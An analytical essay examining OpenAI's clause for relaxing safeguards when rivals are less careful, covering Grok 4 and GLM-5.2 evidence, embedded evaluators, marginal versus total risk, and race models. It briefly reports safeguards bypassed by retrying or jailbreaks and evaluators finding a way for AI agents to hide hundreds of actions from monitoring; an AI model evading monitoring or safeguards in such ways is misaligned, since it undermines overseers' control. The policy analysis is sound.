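xAI released its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". But Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities and simply hadn't published the results. The missing report therefore didn't show that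 the tests or the safeguards were missing too.

*xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) offers more direct evidence, from an outside tester's tests on 10 and 11 July. On 15 July the tester added that simple filters now blocked some queries, apparently including chemical and biological ones, but didn't stop the methods described in the post. The original results were therefore partly out of date within a week.

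xAI published its own results on 20 August, six weeks after the release. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company reported capability tests with the safeguards removed, which a competitor could not have run. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Grok 4 scored 60 per cent through xAI's developer service and 71 per cent in its consumer version, against 22 per cent for human experts. It also beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, by a smaller margin. xAI called biology its area of highest concern, but warned that high scores did not necessarily mean increased risk.

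*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* lists xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that say their best models might substantially help extremists create biological weapons. So OpenAI would have had good grounds to rate Grok 4 High in biology, though the scores don't directly measure what a novice could do. The case for a High rating in cybersecurity was much weaker, because xAI reported that outside testers found the model less able than a human professional to carry out a whole attack.

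By August xAI had also reported safeguards, including filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products. Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's own test set, and at most 1 per cent when testers used jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of refusing. It complied with 14 per cent of malicious tasks that required it to act through software tools. The model card doesn't describe any identity checks, account monitoring or protection against theft, but xAI may have had them.

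OpenAI could point to better outside testing of its own safeguards. Transformer reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found seven "universal" attacks on OpenAI's Agent, and that OpenAI patched them all before release. This is good evidence that OpenAI took care, but it doesn't show how Agent's patched safeguards compared with Grok 4's filters.

In mid-July, outsiders had reason to suspect weak safeguards but had no published capability results. By late August, when they had those results, the safeguards had improved. The public evidence was not good enough on either date to rigorously confirm both the system's capabilities and the weakness of its safeguards, and none of it measured how many people had gained dangerous help they couldn't get elsewhere.

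xAI's plan for models with dangerous capabilities, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes it, is to keep them from answering more than 1 in 20 restricted questions. An outsider can test this, but it covers only part of the protection. If every attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, somebody who tried 20 times would get an answer about 64 per cent of the time, unless xAI noticed and stopped him. Whether 1 in 20 is good enough therefore depends on the monitoring, which OpenAI can't see.

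More recent evidence is easier to find. xAI wrote its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) to comply with California's new law, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports an assessment of dangerous capabilities under that framework. OpenAI would still need its own evidence on anything xAI leaves out.

### A leading open-weight model

In July 2026, AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, against earlier closed models and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It also had the models carry out long attacks on simulated company networks on their own. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

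GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the stronger of the two. On the short tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the networks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The finding on safeguards is easy to make for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its testing. The model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this just by trying again.

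It is uncertain whether GLM-5.2 meets OpenAI's threshold for High capability. On the 32-step attack, it stalled at around step 11 on average, even though the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that it can automate whole attacks, which is one route to a High rating. The short tasks are closer to the other route, finding and exploiting flaws, but AISI didn't apply OpenAI's thresholds, and only 8 of the 70 tasks were at expert level. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by downloading GLM-5.2 and testing it. Its own GPT-5.3-Codex, which GLM-5.2 roughly matched on the short tasks, could serve as a starting point.

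GLM-5.2 plausibly raises baseline risk, but the effect is unmeasured. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model, so attackers can afford more attempts with GLM-5.2. The study doesn't show how many real attackers would use it or how often they would succeed against active defenders.

Even a firm finding about GLM-5.2 would be of limited use to OpenAI. AISI tested only cyber capabilities and warns against drawing conclusions about others, so OpenAI couldn't use the study to justify relaxing its biology safeguards. GLM-5.2 also lags behind the closed models, offering without protection roughly the abilities they had in late 2025 and early 2026. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't claim that open-weight models will match them on the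 same schedule.

### What OpenAI says it knows

In a 30 November 2026 essay, OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It gave the example of the pause in training and evaluation that September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

The clause also uses the word "comparable", although OpenAI's statement wasn't about the clause. If OpenAI doesn't know whether a rival's standards are comparable, it can't rigorously confirm that they aren't. The statement is general, and OpenAI may know more about some developers than others, especially those that release open-weight models. OpenAI was also arguing for shared standards, which gave it a reason to stress how little it knew. Still, the statement suggests that OpenAI could not have met the clause's standard of proof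 for many competitors whose models are closed.

OpenAI proposes to base shared standards partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and it has published its own models' figures. If rivals published theirs, OpenAI could compare the general ability of their models, perhaps even before release. But it would learn nothing about the rivals' safeguards, and little about whether a particular model could help a novice with a pathogen.

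### Whether embedded evaluators could supply the evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". These evaluators could examine the monitoring and account checks that a competitor can't see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information because some would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to study this material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

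CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, got broadly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. If METR found that Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse were weak, OpenAI could read this in a public report by a group with no stake in relaxing OpenAI's rules.

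An earlier review at OpenAI shows how much outsiders miss. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a way for AI agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, though the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators couldn't reveal what it had redacted. A competitor would have learnt that OpenAI's safeguards had flaws, but not enough to judge whether they were weaker than its own.

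OpenAI's larger programme, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is mostly about a different question. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. None of these projects covers identity checks for biology users or the monitoring of customers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the programme, says that none of the four organisations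 will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Critics also say the assessors have less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes the large differences in time and access between assessors. These differences seriously weaken comparisons between companies, because an assessor with six weeks of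 limited access may find fewer faults than one with months of full access, even if the safeguards it examines are worse.

Giving evaluators better access would help OpenAI show that its own safeguards are strong, as the protectiveness condition requires. To confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker, someone would have to ask the same questions inside the rival. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could run the same tests at each if both companies agreed to let it publish a comparison. The companies may refuse, since CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to competitors.

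In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. This is closer to what OpenAI would need to apply the clause than a study of one training run. But a developer with poor safeguards has the most to lose from such an assessment and may refuse it. OpenAI would then have to test the rival's model without inside access. It couldn't treat the refusal as proof of weak safeguards, because a careful company might also refuse to protect its secrets.

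## Whether small added risks keep the total risk small

Even after OpenAI has confirmed everything it needs to know about a rival's system, it must still assess that relaxing its own safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI sets no date from which to measure the increase, and the choice of date matters a great deal if it relaxes safeguards more than once.

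### A limit on the addition or on the total

After an adjustment,

total risk = baseline risk + risk added by the adjustment

The condition mentions overall risk but limits only how much each relaxation adds to it. OpenAI could meet the condition no matter how high that risk had already risen. If the limit applied to total risk instead, each relaxation that added risk would leave less room for the next.

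In an example with invented numbers, a rival releases a dangerous model with few safeguards, creating a 1.0 per cent yearly chance of severe harm. Five other developers, each with a clause like OpenAI's, then release similar models in turn with relaxed safeguards. Each model adds 0.1 percentage points, and each developer thinks an increase of up to a tenth is not meaningful.

| Stage | Total yearly chance | Rise over previous total | Rise over the rival's 1.0% | Total with full safeguards |
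|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's release | 1.0% | – | – | 1.00% |
| First developer | 1.1% | 10% | 10% | 1.01% |
| Second developer | 1.2% | 9.1% | 20% | 1.02% |
| Third developer | 1.3% | 8.3% | 30% | 1.03% |
| Fourth developer | 1.4% | 7.7% | 40% | 1.04% |
| Fifth developer | 1.5% | 7.1% | 50% | 1.05% |

No step raises the total by more than 10 per cent, yet the chance of severe harm ends up half as high again. If all five had kept full safeguards, and each model had added only 0.01 points, the total would be 1.05 per cent. All five also remain more protective than the rival, whose model adds ten times as much risk as any of theirs. (Simply adding the chances overstates the total very slightly. If the risks are independent, it is 1.49 per cent.)

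If severe harm means a $200 billion disaster, the five relaxed models add $1 billion of expected damage a year, compared with $100 million under full safeguards. Each developer is responsible for only a fifth of the $1 billion. One company could produce the same result by relaxing its safeguards five times, because the clause doesn't limit the number of adjustments.

Judging added risk as a percentage of the baseline also makes it easier for a developer to relax its safeguards as the world becomes more dangerous. An extra 0.1 percentage points is a 10 per cent increase when the baseline is 1 per cent, but only a 2 per cent increase when the baseline is 5 per cent, even though the expected number of additional victims is the same.

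*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks marginal risk as a standard and argues that, with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter objected with an extreme example of three developers, each independently 80 per cent likely to cause a disaster. The total chance is then 99.2 per cent, and without one of the developers it would still be 96 per cent, so each adds only 3.2 points, about a thirtieth of the total. The arithmetic is right, but the example supports the post's wider complaint, since each developer's marginal risk looks small only because the other two are so dangerous.

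### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose the five developers reset the baseline after each release, and each adds its full allowance of 10 per cent of the baseline. The total rises from 1.0 per cent to 1.1, then 1.21, and reaches 1.61 per cent after the fifth release. After eight releases, it has more than doubled. If the baseline stays fixed at 1.0 per cent and each developer adds a tenth of that, the total reaches 1.5 per cent after the fifth release. Fixing the baseline therefore helps only a little if every developer gets its own allowance. If all five share one allowance of 0.1 percentage points, the total stops at 1.1 per cent. An equal share would be 0.02 points each, twice what a fully safeguarded model adds.

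The clause fits a moving baseline best, because OpenAI has to assess what difference "doing so" makes, presumably at the time it relaxes.

Two months after OpenAI published the clause, its industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, warned of "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), meaning that many small increases, each acceptable alone, compound into a large one. Williams and colleagues call the gradual version of this problem a "boiling frog" dynamic and think it plausible, especially if no regulator monitors the total. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. Risk grows exponentially if each developer may add a fixed percentage of the latest total, but linearly if each adds the same absolute amount.

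*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper, compares a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reports that developers don't consistently say which they use, and recommends that they make this clear and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. OpenAI rates biology models against the first kind of baseline, the tools of 2021, but apparently uses the second, which moves as new models are released, to decide how far it may relax their safeguards.

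There is also a good case for moving baselines. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed baseline could hold a developer back while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that developers might not be able to keep to it without common standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A strict limit on total risk can even have the absurd effect of blocking a model that adds almost none. Suppose society will tolerate at most a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of severe harm, and a rival's model has already created a 1 per cent chance. The limit would forbid a fully safeguarded model that adds 0.01 percentage points, although blocking it would leave the world almost as dangerous.

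A limit on the total is therefore a poor test for a single release. A limit on the combined effect of all relaxations since the rival's release would make more sense. OpenAI could apply such a limit to its own relaxations alone. Extending it to other developers would require them to share their estimates and someone to add them up.

The Forum also describes the clause as stricter than it is. It says OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that relaxing safeguards will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but the clause requires such confirmation only of the rival's conduct.

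### Adding risk or replacing it

The example assumes that each relaxed model adds 0.1 points. If attackers only switch between equivalent models, each adds almost nothing, and the total stays near 1.0 per cent even after all five developers relax their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly treats the added risk from an open-weight model as minimal if the model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

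Suppose each relaxed model would create a 1.0 per cent chance of severe harm if it were the only dangerous model in the world. If 90 per cent of that harm would happen anyway through the rival's model, the relaxed model adds 0.1 percentage points, as in the table. If 99 per cent would happen anyway, it adds 0.01 points, no more than the example allows for a model with full safeguards. A difference of only nine percentage points in the share of harm that would happen anyway therefore separates an alarming total from a harmless one, and nobody has measured that share.

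The five additions may also overlap. If the first relaxed model reaches some people who couldn't use the rival's, and the other four reach only those same people, the total would stop at 1.1 per cent. It would rise to 1.5 per cent only if each model enabled harm that none of the earlier ones did.

Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a developer lowers its protections to a competitor's level. Attackers must know about the competitor's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. An attacker may have used ChatGPT for years but never heard of a small developer's model. Different models may be good at different parts of the same task, so an attacker could gain from using both.

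It helps to separate the ways in which a model can increase harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm from one type of attack as

number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If criminals only switch from a rival's model to OpenAI's, the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage per success stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals a year use the rival's model to attack companies. Two per cent succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage, so the total is $200 million. OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards, and 400 of the criminals switch to its model. If the two models are equally useful, the total stays at $200 million.

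But OpenAI's model may be more reliable, so that 3 per cent of those using it succeed. It may also be easier to use, so that another 100 people who couldn't have got the rival's model working make an attempt. The number of successes then rises from 20 to 27, and the damage rises to $270 million. More than half of the increase comes from criminals who switched from the rival's model.

A cheaper model has a similar effect because it lets an attacker try more often. But if OpenAI drops identity checks and still monitors its users closely, a careful attacker may stay with a rival that monitors nobody, in which case dropping the checks adds little harm. The harm added by dropping one safeguard therefore depends on which others OpenAI keeps.

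How people get access to a model also matters. Anterola and colleagues multiply their estimate by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through a developer's servers. The factor is lower for restricted access and can be higher for open weights, which people can copy and modify. They stress that their values are illustrative. Still, two models with identical test scores might not replace each other if people get access to them in different ways.

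Risks from a model's own misbehaviour add up across models, because no attacker is choosing between them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control. A second such model could double the probability, and each might increase the risk from the other.

The LessWrong post compares this with two careless laboratories that each have a 1 per cent chance per month of starting a pandemic. Over a year, the chance of a pandemic is about 11 per cent with one such laboratory and about 21 per cent with two. The comparison doesn't apply to misuse, because an attacker may need only one model.

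### Evidence for a small addition

The best-known method for assessing marginal risk comes from a debate about whether developers should release open-weight models at all. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measured the added risk of such models against existing technology, closed models or another relevant reference point. They proposed six steps:

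1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of these steps. In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images altered without the subject's consent, because open models let non-experts make images of specific people and good defences seemed hard to build. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024, long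 before open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 could rival recent closed models at short hacking tasks.

OpenAI would have to use this method with a different burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues asked whether critics had shown that open models increased risk, and an incomplete study did not show this. Under the clause, OpenAI has to assess that relaxing safeguards does not meaningfully increase risk, so a gap in the evidence ought to count against relaxing them. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their method isn't a complete guide to release decisions, since it doesn't weigh risks against benefits, cover dangers that nobody has thought of, or make developers coordinate.

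Marginal risk is popular partly because absolute risk is hard to measure. Catastrophes are rare, and a developer can compare two models on the same tests much more easily than it can estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic. But OpenAI can't tell from that comparison alone whether an increase is meaningful. In cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues use a rough estimate of $500 billion for the yearly damage from cybercrime without AI, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. An extra $1 billion of damage would be 0.2 per cent of the $500 billion estimate and 6 per cent of the reported losses. Neither figure is the right baseline for severe harm, because most of this damage is ordinary crime, but they show how much the percentage depends on the baseline.

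In biology, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to derive any defensible number. The effect of safeguards is uncertain too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that many protective measures for frontier AI are recent, and that some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. OpenAI can't know how much harm dropping a safeguard would add unless it knows how much harm the safeguard prevents. For now, its assessment in biology would be mostly expert judgement.

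*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes basing the scrutiny of an open-weight model on how it compares with the best closed models. Models that surpass them would get the most intensive testing, and those well below them would need only lighter measures. This is a sensible way to ration testing, but the baseline moves. As the best closed models improve, a dangerous open-weight model could qualify for lighter scrutiny while remaining just as useful to an attacker. The framework also acknowledges that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm could follow, because later modification can further weaken a model's protections.

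### The gpt-oss study

The nearest measured case is OpenAI's own release of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous the larger model could become in the hands of a skilled, well-funded attacker. They trained private versions of it to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared these versions with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and in biology also with three open-weight models from other developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

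On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss was about level with the best open-weight model on one, slightly ahead on another and within the margin of error on a third. It was clearly better than all the open-weight models on the fourth, which covers practical laboratory problems. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than the DeepSeek model with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier.

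The cybersecurity results are less useful for judging marginal risk, because gpt-oss was compared only with o3. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models completed the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High capability in either area. The clause did not apply because there was no High-level safeguard requirement to relax. But OpenAI used the comparison with other developers' models in deciding to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave such comparisons more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do little about an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. This is also a reason to worry about the total risk, since nobody can undo what such a release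 adds to it.

The study has several weaknesses, some of which could make its estimate of the added risk too high and others too low. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same additional training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overstated gpt-oss's contribution. On the other hand, a determined attacker with better data or tools might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Some results are uncertain by several points, as much as the differences they are meant to detect. Most of the tests are also harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

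The study also compares only test scores. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in how easy they are to run or modify and in how often they make things up. Such differences help determine whether an attacker switches models or a new attacker appears. Their cybersecurity results show why reliability matters. They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker working on their own copy of the software might manage that many tries, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a company's live network probably couldn't.

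The gpt-oss study compares what models can do once their refusals are gone. A study to inform decisions under the clause would also need to estimate how much harm a particular safeguard on a High model still prevents when a rival's model is available.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. A series of open-weight releases could raise capabilities to the High or Critical level even if no single release looked like a clear jump, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. For example, if each of five releases scored 4 points higher on a test than the model before it, the fifth would score 20 points higher than the model that preceded the first. gpt-oss is now one of the existing models that the next developer can compare its own model with.

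This advice came out four months after OpenAI's clause, which contains no such check on absolute risk. OpenAI's general rule that safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk could provide one, if the rule still applies in full when OpenAI uses the clause.

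## How the clause changes the incentives of competing developers

OpenAI published the clause, so a rival can read it before deciding how careful to be. The rival's decision depends on what it gains from carelessness and how much it would lose if OpenAI became less careful too. An estimate of added risk treats the rival's conduct as fixed, so it omits the clause's effect on that conduct.

### When each developer gains by relaxing

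Suppose OpenAI and one rival each choose whether to keep strict safeguards or relax them. The payoffs below are invented. Each is the developer's profit minus its own losses from accidents and a damaged reputation. OpenAI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rival stays careful | Rival relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stays careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| OpenAI relaxes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each developer gets one more point by relaxing, whatever the other does. They therefore both relax and get 2 points each, although they would each have got 3 if both had stayed careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how it could arise in AI. One company cuts its spending on safety, security and impact evaluation to move faster, and its competitors cut theirs to keep up in the race. In the extreme case, they cut so much that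 even the winner barely benefits.

If OpenAI promised to stay careful whatever happened, the rival could relax and get a payoff of 4. Under a conditional policy, OpenAI stays careful only as long as the rival does, so the rival gets 3 by staying careful and 2 by relaxing. With these payoffs, publishing an exception makes the rival more careful than an unconditional promise would.

The clause deters a rival from relaxing its safeguards only if OpenAI responds strongly and quickly, and the conditions that protect the public from OpenAI's own relaxation make both difficult. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival and must not add meaningful risk, so it can relax only part of the way. A full response would lower the rival's payoff from 4 to 2. If OpenAI's response is less than half as strong, the rival still gets more than the 3 it would get by keeping its safeguards. Delay has a similar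 effect. If a model sells for a year and OpenAI needs more than six months to confirm the facts, the rival gains by relaxing even if OpenAI then responds in full.

The rival must also prefer both developers being careful to both being careless, and it may not. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models two developers that split a market benefit *b* each round in proportion to their speed. A developer that skips safety precautions is *s* times as fast as one that takes them, but taking them has a cost *c*. Two safe developers each get b/2 − c, and two unsafe ones each get b/2. If only one is safe, it gets b/(s+1) − c and the other gets sb/(s+1).

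With b = 8, c = 1 and s = 3, two developers get 3 each if both are careful and 4 each if both are careless. A rival with these payoffs has no reason to fear that OpenAI will become careless too. A disaster could reduce the payoff from carelessness, but a self-interested developer will count only its own share of the damage.

### When each prefers care if the other is careful

The payoffs look different if customers value safety or an accident would cost the developer a great deal.

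| | Rival stays careful | Rival relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stays careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| OpenAI relaxes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each developer now does best by matching the other, whether that means keeping safeguards or relaxing them. Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends largely on what each expects the other to do.

An unconditional promise works well here because a rival that believes OpenAI will stay careful gets 4 by doing the same and only 3 by relaxing. The clause gives the rival the same reason to be careful, and OpenAI avoids getting only 1 if the rival relaxes anyway. But if OpenAI wrongly concludes that the rival has relaxed and relaxes in response, the rival's best reply is to relax too. Neither then gains by returning to strict safeguards alone. OpenAI's duty to "rigorously confirm" the facts helps prevent this mistake, although it slows OpenAI's response in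 the first game.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how the level of risk can turn one game into the other. Two developers that are always safe get 59 points each, and two unsafe developers get 68 each. When an unsafe developer competes with a safe one, the unsafe developer gets 121.6 and the safe one gets 5.4. But a disaster may wipe out an unsafe developer's points. If the chance of this is below about 51.5 per cent, the only stable outcome is for both developers to be unsafe. Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, it is also stable for both to be safe, and above 92.1 per cent, both being safe is the only stable outcome.

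These thresholds depend on the chosen payoffs, so they don't show how dangerous real systems must be before developers become careful, but the general pattern is still relevant. The first table is probably more accurate for misuse, because most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people outside the company whose model the attacker used.

### Two models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success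 as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also makes its own victory more dangerous, which costs it ε times the 1/n chance that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

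s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 would therefore choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for better-informed teams, which yield these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
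|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them. However, extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that knows the runner-up is close takes risks to stay in front.

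Suppose OpenAI has a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5, and a rival has 0.6 and 0.2. If each developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, the rival wins by 0.4 to 0.3, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If OpenAI cuts its safety level to 0.3, it wins by 0.5 to 0.4 and is still more protective than the rival. The chance of disaster falls to 70 per cent, so in this example the clause makes the world safer.

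But the rival can respond by cutting its safety to 0.05, which puts it ahead again by 0.55 to 0.5, and OpenAI then has to cut further. Even if the rival drops all precautions, OpenAI can still win with a safety level just below 0.2, which brings the chance of disaster back to about 80 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of step-by-step decline a ratchet effect. The protectiveness condition doesn't prevent it here, because OpenAI's safety level never falls below its rival's.

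The model has only one winner, and only the winner's safety matters. The model is therefore a better fit for a race towards a system that might escape human control than for misuse, where an attacker can choose among several companies' products.

In a later model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms respond to each other over time. Each chooses how quickly to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a common disaster, and the risk grows as that firm moves further past it. The firms can either race or limit the danger by pacing themselves.

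Fudenberg and Koh first consider strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. Pacing is encouraged by a high risk of disaster, fast progress on safety, and high continuing earnings, perhaps because firms with high earnings have more to lose. Racing is the only equilibrium when these are low, and pacing is the only one when they are high. In between, either can be an equilibrium. This broadly resembles the result from the two payoff tables, although the firms here choose a speed instead of a level of safeguards. A conditional policy such as OpenAI's could matter most in the middle range, where each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

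Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide new capabilities before deploying them. Knowledge is dangerous in the earlier model, but teams there choose their safety level only once, so knowing more can't help them catch a team that breaks an understanding. The later model fits the clause better because the clause depends on OpenAI responding to what it learns. It also shows why it matters that OpenAI will seldom know enough about a rival's system to respond before its release.

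Having more companies also makes restraint harder, according to research by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). They show that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

### Staying above the least careful developer

Suppose three developers of dangerous models score 8, 7 and 3 on a ten-point scale of protection, and all follow a clause like OpenAI's. Unless the risk condition stops them earlier, the first two can lower their safeguards to 4, while the third stays at 3.

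The clause gives the third developer no reason to improve, but it weakens one reason not to. When the others were at 8 and 7, the third saved the cost of five points of protection compared with one and four compared with the other. Raising its score to 6 would have given up most of that saving. Once the others have fallen to 4, it saves only one point, so it has less of an advantage to protect.

Suppose the third developer later rises to 6, perhaps because a government has demanded it. The other two promised to "keep" their safeguards more protective, so they must now rise to at least 7. The third developer's improvement has raised all three scores, and its advantage from having weaker safeguards is still one point. If the first two had never relaxed, though, the scores would now be 8, 7 and 6, and protection would have been better in the meantime.

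Restoring a safeguard also takes time. A company that has dismissed its monitoring staff can't quickly rehire them, and released model weights can't be recalled at all. OpenAI sets no deadline for catching up, so the first two developers could stay at 4 for months while the third, the original reason for relaxing, was at 6.

If the third developer rose to 8, the first would have to reach 9 to stay more protective, even though it started at 8. It could presumably end the adjustment and go back to 8 instead, but the clause has no explicit provision for this.

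### Deterrence by exposure

A careless developer might also fear publicity. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which outsiders may discover that a developer has ignored safety. If they do, nobody adopts its products and it earns nothing from them.

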